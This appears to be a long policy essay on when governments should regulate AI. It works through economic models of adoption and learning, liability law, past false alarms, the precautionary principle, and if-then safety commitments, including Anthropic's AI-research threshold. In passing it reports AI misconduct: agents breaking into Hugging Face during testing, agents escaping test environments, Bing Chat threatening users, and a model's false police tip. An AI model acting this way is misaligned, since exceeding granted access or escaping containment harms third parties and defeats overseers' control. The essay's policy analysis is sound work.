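For example, a government that starts at 35% and sees no harm at half adoption would go down to about 21%.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible, so the government can drop AI in the second period if it proves harmful. Full adoption in the first period is then worth

*b* − *µd* + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b*,

where *δ* is a number a little below 1 that makes later benefits count for less. The first two terms are what the government expects from the first period. The last is the second-period benefit, which it collects only if AI has turned out to be harmless. The total is positive when *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.) A government that could learn nothing would adopt AI only if *µ* were below *b*/*d*.

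With the invented values *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, a government that cannot learn from adopting AI adopts it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the government can learn, the limit rises to about 39%. At 35%, it expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that it will then know AI is harmless and gain 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.585 today. The expected net gain is 0.185, so the government should adopt AI to find out whether it is harmful, even though it expects to lose at first.

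Reversibility strengthens the result because information is worth more to a government that can act on it. If adoption is irreversible, second-period adoption can't be lower than first-period adoption, and whatever spread early keeps doing damage. Solving the model with the same numbers gives these levels of first-period adoption:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
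|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | full | full | 69% |
| 28% | none | full | 42% |
| 35% | none | full | none |
| 50% | none | none | none |

When adoption can't be reversed, the optimistic government in the top row slows down, while the mildly pessimistic one in the second row still runs a partial trial. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find the opposite, that learning favours delay, because they assume people learn about harm over time however little they use AI.

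Gans's assumption fits some harms well. His example is a social media algorithm that looks innocuous at first but changes people's behaviour once it is widespread. That effect would have been hard to test in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that limited use inside the company revealed failures that tests had missed, so the company paused access and restored it after adding safeguards.

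But OpenAI learned this from limited use. In Gans's model, the chance of seeing harm rises in proportion to adoption, so a small trial reveals little. If a closely monitored trial with a few hundred users can reveal most of what there is to know, a government has much less reason to hurry wider adoption. I expect this to be true of many failures of the AI model itself, but not of effects on schools or job markets, which depend on how millions of people respond.

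The harm must also be small enough to survive and learn from. Gans deals with harms such as job loss, misinformation and cyberattacks, and sets aside catastrophic risk and concentration of power. If *d* is 100 instead of 4, the government should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below about 1.9%, compared with 1% without learning. In the two-period model, the chance of harm that a government should accept is always less than twice what it would be without learning. More periods would raise the value of learning, but a catastrophe could leave no later periods in which to use the lesson.

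Lessons from one model may not apply to the next, either. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made this point in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He thinks learning from releases works best when they are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of frontier AI. Reversing course may also be hard, for the reason Collingridge gave, and Gans suggests funding alternative designs in advance to keep switching possible.

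### What existing law covers

Existing laws stay in force while legislators wait to pass new ones. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm cites this case to show that negligence law already applies to AI. Laws on fraud, discrimination, price-fixing and identity theft also apply. Judges can adapt these laws as disputes arise, without having to predict what AI will do. In a 2024 statement quoted by the R Street Institute, the Massachusetts attorney general's office wrote that state consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

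The Air Canada case was easy because it involved one customer, one company and a small sum of money. Other cases may be harder. If criminals attack a hospital with a modified open-weight model, the victims may never find out which model was used, let alone show that its developer was negligent. A company also can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the possible harm is largest.

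Courts are also slow. The Los Angeles Times reported that on November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable. A final ruling could take years.

Relying on liability can also discourage innovation. Gans argues that legal uncertainty can have this effect, citing research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But that uncertainty came from liability law, which people who favor waiting want to rely on. Companies that don't know what a court will later call negligent might sometimes prefer a clear rule.

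### Alarms that did not come true

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By then, several outside researchers had reproduced the work in whole or in part. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the largest version. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it later described its caution as "outsized" relative to the model's apparent power.

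This was a false alarm in that the feared wave of misuse didn't come, but it is weaker evidence that the caution was a mistake. The finding of no misuse could only cover the smaller versions, because the largest was just coming out. Miles Brundage, who was at OpenAI in 2019 and helped to plan the release, criticised this later account on X. He wrote that the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Nolan reports that Brundage worried the company was now setting up a burden of proof that requires overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before people act. The delay also had little downside, since it held back one company's model for nine months.

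In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No general pause followed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, write that with hindsight the letter "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Their judgement carries some weight because they themselves propose a form of restraint, an adjustable cap on how fast developers scale AI up. They wrote in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, but that event did too little damage to overturn their claim about harm. Nobody can observe whether six months of work on safety protocols would have prevented some of the later failures.

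Neither episode shows the downsides of an early rule, since one was a company's choice and the other was a request that laboratories ignored. But they show that well-informed people can be wrong about when danger will arrive, and that people may stop heeding repeated warnings. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw a repeat of the GPT-2 episode, especially once Anthropic had added safeguards and released a similar model. The GPT-2 warning was about what people might do with fluent text. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that Mythos differed in an important way because it had already found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

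Supporters of waiting also cite commercial spaceflight as a success. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. ICLE credits this with helping a new industry to grow. However, the FAA still licensed launches, investigated accidents and protected the public on the ground. Only passengers went without the new safety rules, and they had to give informed consent. Most people whom a frontier AI system could harm have not consented to the risk, and no equivalent agency licenses each release. The ban has also lasted longer than planned, and such a ban can evidently continue after the regulator has learned what it needed. ICLE gives the ban's end date as 2023 and thinks the FAA now has enough flight data to write good standards, but Thierer gives the date as 2028.

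### Watching closely and acting quickly

The case for waiting depends heavily on what governments do in the meantime. prof serious proposes an "observatory" with access to data on how people use AI and to reports of incidents and near misses, and with enough technical staff to interpret them. It could take its findings directly to bodies that can order changes to a system or restrict a use. Those bodies could then act on evidence from tests and near misses before anyone is hurt.

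This proposal is demanding, and most of it would have to be in place before any harm occurs. Someone has to hire the staff, secure the data and give officials the power to intervene. Gans calls such preparation a form of insurance and includes social security, education and cybersecurity in it. Present arrangements fall well short. Anthropic took two months to detect and report its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the EU's reporting duty would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

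An observatory would also need new law, because companies have reasons to keep near misses private. The two main statements of the position would conflict here if Thierer's moratorium covered reporting duties, because it would block the information that prof serious needs. A government that passed the moratorium without building the observatory would have little reason to expect a timely warning.

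Governments can sometimes move fast without a statute. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* discusses press reports that in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable model in response to the US government, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at first. These cases support the rapid-response premise, but the blog post also warns that an increasingly authoritarian government could use such power to shape how models describe the world. Officials improvising in an emergency have fewer limits on what they can demand than officials applying a rule written beforehand.

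### What should persuade a supporter of waiting to act

Chisholm would accept a rule before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it. Several observations would meet this standard. Repeated tests might show that a model substantially helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Agents might keep breaking out of test environments after developers had supposedly fixed the problem. Courts might dismiss claims by people whom AI had clearly harmed because no existing law applied. Or a developer might be about to publish the weights of a model with a proven dangerous ability. Waiting for use to reveal the harm would then make no sense, because nobody could recall the model afterwards.

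The Hugging Face break-in arguably already meets the standard for one narrow rule, a duty to report near misses. The danger has been identified, and Europe's reporting law has a specific gap that this duty would fill without restricting what anyone builds. Someone who takes the case for waiting seriously should probably support the duty now, while still opposing licences or a general pause.

At least one lawmaker has responded this way to a demonstrated ability. According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking capabilities motivated her to support a draft federal law on frontier AI. By early August 2026, she and Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fortune (2026) says would cover transparency, oversight and incident reporting. In 2025, Thierer had quoted Obernolte as an ally against a patchwork of state rules.

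## The case for acting before harm is shown

Waiting for evidence is a good plan only if the evidence comes before the worst of the harm. People who want governments to act earlier doubt that it will, because they think the gravest harms from AI may be permanent and clear proof of them may come only after they have happened. If so, a government that insists on strong proof will rarely regulate something harmless, but it will often act too late to prevent serious harm.

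A comparison with nuclear power in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) shows why permanence matters. US regulators revised their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Those who fear an AI takeover expect no second chance of this kind, because the people who would write the better rules would no longer be in charge. A natural reply, also in that paper, is that most AI failures today are visible and happen repeatedly, so society can improve its oversight before the stakes get high. The Hugging Face break-in supports this reply to some extent, since it alarmed people while doing fairly little damage. But nothing guarantees that failures will keep growing in small steps, and some harms well short of a takeover are permanent too, such as deaths from an engineered disease. (Early measures can also be irreversible, since nobody gets back the money already spent on them, a complication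 familiar from the economics of climate delay.)

### How a standard of proof trades errors

An invented example shows the effect of a high standard of proof. Suppose a technology raises 100 possible dangers, 20 of them real. Under a strict standard, the government acts in time on 5 real dangers and 1 imaginary one. Under a looser standard, it acts on 15 real dangers and 20 imaginary ones. As in the earlier example, each rule imposes a burden of 10 units, and each real danger does 100 units of harm unless a rule prevents it.

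The strict standard produces 6 rules and misses 15 real dangers, for a total loss of 1,560. The looser standard produces 35 rules and misses 5 dangers, for a loss of 850, even though more than half of its rules were unnecessary. If each missed danger did only 20 units of harm, the strict standard would have the lower loss, 360 compared with 450. The two losses are equal when each missed danger does 29 units of harm, about three times the loss from a rule.

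The standard of proof should therefore fall as the possible harm grows, provided that people can tell real dangers from imaginary ones better than chance. They can in the example, where 20% of all the dangers are real but 43% of the rules under the looser standard deal with real ones.

### Why the evidence may be skewed

Supporters of early action also doubt that the existing evidence is a fair sample. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that AI research tends to miss certain harms. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Similarly, outsiders could not see the parts of METR's November 2026 assessment that Anthropic redacted.

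Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still show subtler prejudice in what it associates with them. Harms that have never occurred leave no data. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

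Industry also does much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. An analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethical principles.

All of these biases would make AI look safer than it is. There are probably also biases in the other direction, which Casper and colleagues don't discuss. Researchers who worry about catastrophe design tests to bring out alarming behaviour, and a frightening result gets more attention than a dull one. It's therefore hard to say whether the published evidence, taken together, makes AI look safer or more dangerous than it is. Secrecy is the strongest part of Casper and colleagues' case, because a company has little reason to hide good news about safety.

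Casper and colleagues' most pointed argument is that industries promoted biased science in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and told the public that the evidence was too weak to justify action. They call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook". They print three unlabelled quotations that sound much alike and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

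The case of smoking shows that people can use a demand for evidence to stall, but not that everyone who makes the demand is stalling. By 1965 several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had endorsed the link. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause mass deaths. A better test of good faith is whether someone who asks for more evidence also supports measures that would produce it.

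Casper and colleagues propose fifteen such measures. They separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to require the label sooner. Their list includes registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, written shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

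Rules that require companies to document dangers would also correct a side effect of liability law. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can lose them a lawsuit, so a company that fears being sued has a reason not to write dangers down. Many who favour waiting would rely on the courts alone, which may reduce the evidence available.

Casper and colleagues say the downside of registration is that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible". That seems right for registration, but independent assessments of a frontier model are more burdensome, and they help only if officials have the staff to understand them.

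### Evidence other than observed harm

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because nobody had observed the risks it addressed. He also asked a group of experts how California should govern frontier AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) replied that evidence-based policy should draw on observed harm as well as comparison with past cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

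Bommasani and colleagues' historical cases include some successful projections. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Experts were writing about weak computer security by 1976. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines on the internet, spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but did not change the internet's basic design, and by the time the internet was commercial it was too late to rebuild it securely. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

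A projection is only as good as the theory behind it. Physics explains why a nuclear weapon explodes and much of why carbon dioxide warms the planet, but no theory of similar quality predicts what a more capable AI model will do. In a passage of *AI Snake Oil* quoted by Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of AGI risk because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Recent experience partly supports them, since the AI Futures Project had considered the speed-up it reported in November 2026 very unlikely. But its forecast was too low, so poor calibration is not obviously a reason to be less concerned.

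The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also first author of a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticise that article sharply, partly because five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not list. But the California report recommends much of what these critics want, including independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. It does not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

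### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Even with more information, a society would still have to decide how quickly to adopt a technology that might be dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives a formal argument for adopting such technologies slowly.

In one economic model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but a disaster may occur at some unknown date, after which the new technology does damage wherever people use it. Sectors using it would then be better off switching back, but some can't. Schools that depend on language models, for example, might be unable to remove them even after finding that they harm learning. As years pass without a disaster, the government becomes more confident that none is coming.

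Before any disaster, the government should use the new technology in a sector if

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *µλη* × [*Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates. The parameter *α* measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and *δ* is the damage it does after a disaster, per unit of quality. The probability *µ* is the chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, *λ* is its hazard rate, the chance per year that it happens given that it has not happened yet. The probability that the sector can't switch back is *η*, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which makes later output count for less. The left side is the extra output the sector gets now, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck.

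Suppose that both technologies start with a quality of 1, and let *α* = 1.2, *δ* = 2, *η* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.05 and *g*ₒ = 0.01. Adopting the new technology gains 0.2 a year. If disaster strikes and the sector is stuck with the new technology, it loses the old technology's output, worth 1 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 25 today. It also produces 1.2 a year while doing 2 of damage, a net loss of 0.8 that grows with the technology. If the new technology grows at 3% a year, those losses are worth 0.8 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 40 today, which brings the total loss to 65. The chance per year of suffering this loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × *µ*, where *µ* is the probability of disaster, so the expected loss is 3.25*µ* a year. Adoption is worthwhile only if 3.25*µ* is less than 0.2, so *µ* must be below about 6%.

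If the new technology grows at 4%, the net losses in a stuck sector are worth 0.8 / 0.01 = 80 instead of 40, and the limit falls to about 4%. A better technology should spread more slowly, because its damage grows faster too. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, since most of the benefits lie far in the future and a late start loses only a small part of them.

| Case | Expected loss per year | Adopt when *µ* is below |
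|---|---|---|
| New technology grows at 3% | 3.25*µ* | 6.2% |
| New technology grows at 4% | 5.25*µ* | 3.8% |
| 3% growth, but only a 10% chance of getting stuck | 0.65*µ* | 31% |
| 3% growth, and a firm that counts 1.4 of the 2 units of damage | 1.75*µ* | 11% |
| 3% growth, damage fixed at 2 | 1.08*µ* | 18% |
| 4% growth, damage fixed at 2 | 0.89*µ* | 22% |

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer. If *δ* is spread evenly between 1.2 and 5.2, with 3% growth and everything else as before, about 8% of sectors should use the new technology when the probability of disaster is 10%, about 28% when it is 5%, and about 68% when it is 2.5%. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up as the government becomes confident that no disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman use values they consider reasonable for AI, including a 20% initial chance of disaster,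 and find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

Private firms would adopt the technology sooner because they bear only part of the damage. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. The firm in the table adopts once the probability is below 11%, although society would want it to wait until the probability falls to 6%. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, but officials would need to know a great deal about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman's simpler alternative is to keep the technology out of the sectors with the largest possible damage until a set date and allow it in the others.

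### What the model depends on

The surprising result about growth depends on damage rising in proportion to capability. If the damage is instead fixed at 2 a year, the limits become 18% and 22%, and faster growth favours faster adoption because the technology's benefits outgrow the damage sooner. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) say the damage must also be large for the result to hold. Proportional damage seems a reasonable assumption for cyberattacks and disinformation, which a better model makes more effective. It is harder to defend for a harm such as pupils learning less because they use a chatbot.

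The hazard rate is constant in the model, and it doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt. If the danger instead rises as AI becomes more capable, quiet early years are less reassuring than the model implies, and adoption could speed up just as the risk grows. If people learn about harm mainly by using AI, delay teaches them little and Gans's argument for faster adoption becomes stronger. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, an adjustable cap on the speed of growth gives the best guarantee in the worst case, however the learning happens. (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a pause between model generations that would work somewhat like such a cap.)

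Acemoglu and Lensman also assume risk neutrality, so a loss of 100 is ten times as bad as a loss of 10. Most people give more weight than that to avoiding ruin, which would usually favour more caution. Extinction is hard to include because the model measures damage in lost output. The formula also cannot be used when growth reaches the discount rate, because the value of future output becomes infinite. In the example, this rules out growth of 5% a year or more, and the most dramatic forecasts for growth from AI are well above that.

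In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so the result supports restricting where people use AI, but not pausing its development. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a slower rollout to customers would not have prevented the break-in.

Applying the 6% limit requires an estimate of *µ*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. This is above both limits, but the comparison is poor. The study's examples of catastrophe include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, whereas a stuck sector in the worked example permanently does more damage each year than it produces.

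### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Environmental law has a much older argument for early action, the precautionary principle. Its weak form, which governments adopted in similar wording in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, which a meeting of environmentalists set out in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Applied to AI, the strong form would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown it to be safe.

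The legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds the weak form of the precautionary principle unobjectionable. But in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argues that the strong form "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because there are risks on every side. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2001, US officials were debating a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives in that time. Spending on that scale also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, $200 million of regulatory costs could lead to as many as 30 deaths.

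The same problem arises with AI models that are good at hacking. Withholding them from everyone protects software from attackers, but it stops defenders from using them to find and repair flaws first.

This objection is convincing against the strong form as a general rule, but less so against particular early measures, because a government can compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting. Some arguments about AI still come close to the strong form. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from wording close to the Rio Declaration and note general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". The chance that humanity dies in a pandemic that better AI would have prevented is also non-zero, so a duty to act on any such risk would support both restricting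 AI and improving it.

### Precautions against catastrophe

Sunstein's *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005) proposes a narrower replacement for that principle, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which applies to catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein thinks regulators facing such risks might do best to follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

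The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the maximin rule with a choice between two gambles. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is clearly more sensible. Building on John Rawls, Gardiner would use maximin when the threat is realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they give up.

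Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers how this applies to AI. He doubts that anyone can say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. If he's right, nobody can reliably estimate *µ* in Acemoglu and Lensman's condition either, so their model is more useful for showing what should make a government cautious than for setting a limit. But AI doesn't fit well with the requirement that people care little about the gains because, in Sunstein's view, eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

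He would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society loses by ruling it out. Regulators can often give rough answers to both questions without estimating probabilities. If a technology could bring in $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, banning it makes little sense, even though a ban follows from maximin.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) suggests that regulators facing irreversible harms buy an "option", accepting some loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. With AI, this could mean training inspectors, testing shutdown procedures, or having developers hold back a model's weights until outsiders have examined it. The first two sacrifice little if the danger never arrives. Holding back weights sacrifices more because it delays useful research, but publishing them is irreversible. Banning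 a whole class of models would sacrifice far more, and would be justified under Sunstein's two questions only if the worst case were both credible and much worse than anything the ban might cause.

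## The case for rules that tighten when a threshold is crossed

Supporters of waiting and supporters of early action disagree about how likely the danger is and how much warning there will be. A government doesn't always have to settle that disagreement before making a plan. With an if-then commitment, it can decide now what it would do about a danger and what measurement would count as a sign of it, then leave developers alone until that sign appears.

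The small decision worked through earlier shows when this is a good deal. There, a danger had a 20% chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm, and a rule costing 10 would prevent it. Now add a third option. The government spends 1 unit on tests and preparation, and applies the rule only if a test raises the alarm. Suppose the test raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there is no danger, and let *m* be the chance that it misses a real danger until too late. The expected cost is

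1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × (100*m* + 10(1 − *m*)) = 3.8 + 18*m*.

Acting now costs 10, so the threshold rule costs less as long as the test misses fewer than about 34% of real dangers. Waiting costs 2 + 18*p*, where *p* is the chance of getting no usable warning without the test. The threshold rule costs less than waiting if the test lowers that chance by more than ten percentage points. A mediocre test could meet both conditions. But if the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rule costs less than acting now only if the test misses fewer than about 3% of real dangers. Threshold rules therefore look best for serious harms that society would survive. People most often propose them for catastrophes, where they need very good tests.

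### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, details one commitment in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), about AI that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to help a non-expert produce and release a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model crosses it if, with the model's advice, a college-educated person with no relevant expertise and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend would have a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of succeeding.

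Nobody can test this directly, since the experiment would involve releasing weapons. Researchers could instead ask novices to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert advise novices over chat, as a future model might, and turn the points where the novices got stuck into questions for real models. Most testers in 2024 used even simpler tests, such as biology and chemistry quizzes. A model that does badly on an easy quiz probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the response starts when tests suggest the ability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

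Under this measure, the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release or even store the model, so it would probably have to pause development as the model nears the tripwire. One benefit is that the company knows what safeguards it has to build and roughly by when.

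Someone also has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2024 developers mostly made these judgments themselves, though some planned to involve their boards and outside auditors. Karnofsky thought companies would not keep voluntary promises for long if doing so meant giving up large commercial opportunities, and that the approach would eventually need qualified auditors and regulation. He imagined that governments might be able to start writing such regulation in about two years, which is roughly now.

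He also thinks if-then commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small events. Weaker entry-level hiring would be an example, because no test of a single model would reveal it.

### What companies promise

OpenAI's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, graded dangerous abilities from "low" to "critical". The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. Google DeepMind listed critical levels of ability but chose the response case by case. Anthropic matched levels of ability to levels of security, and promised to pause release or development if its security was not ready.

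Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They note that a few jurisdictions are turning some of the practices into law, although most remain voluntary. The frameworks have probably affected some decisions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The companies acted on a doubt without waiting for proof, which is how Karnofsky's buffer should work. But this was a fairly easy case, because they could still release the models.

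A promise to stop is harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't. Its current policy, in force since July, separates what the company plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Karnofsky had foreseen that careful developers might hold back while careless ones raced ahead. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a rival that wasn't following them came close to building a more capable model. The promise would then at least stay in force until a specific event ended it.

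### Anthropic's research threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace at which the company's models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline. AI's own research work must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Under the policy, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

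Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that better methods would have to arrive about two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because models also improve when developers use more computing power. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive (the squares of two and three). Cotra thinks the required multiple may now be about ten, since ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up.

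In its public *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic said its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

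METR read the unpublished version and published its verdict on November 5. It calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97 and, as Zinner reports, judged that the public version had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

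Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

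The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The consequences of the determination are less clear, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy for this stage includes recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and doing security research. These measures could catch some problems, but they don't slow the research.

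### Thresholds that rest on forecasts

Anthropic had a good reason to take expectations into account, because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, as it told investors. By the time test scores show a faster trend, the company has already done the research that led to those scores.

Suppose, for example, that the pace of progress rises by 0.1 times the baseline every month, the data lag by six months, and a company plans to respond when the pace doubles. If it waits for the data to show a doubling, it will respond when the pace is already 2.6 times the baseline. If it uses its own estimate of the current pace, with an error of up to 0.3 either way, it will respond when the pace is between 1.7 and 2.3 times the baseline. The estimate is the better trigger unless its error can exceed 0.6, the error caused by the lag.

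This assumes an honest estimate, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's. According to Zinner, the process notes to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) list forecasts for future models among the material that redactions kept METR from discussing. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. An observed threshold leaves some data for an auditor to examine later. But when a company says it does not expect to cross a threshold, nobody can prove it wrong at the time, and it can later say that events surprised it.

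The company declared the threshold met when it could probably have defended waiting. That counts in its favour, but the circumstances were unusual, because a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides an important risk. A regulator could create some of the same pressure for honesty by requiring developers to file their forecasts confidentially and comparing them with what happens. This would show within a year or two whether a company's forecasts were consistently too low, though that may be too long to wait.

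### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

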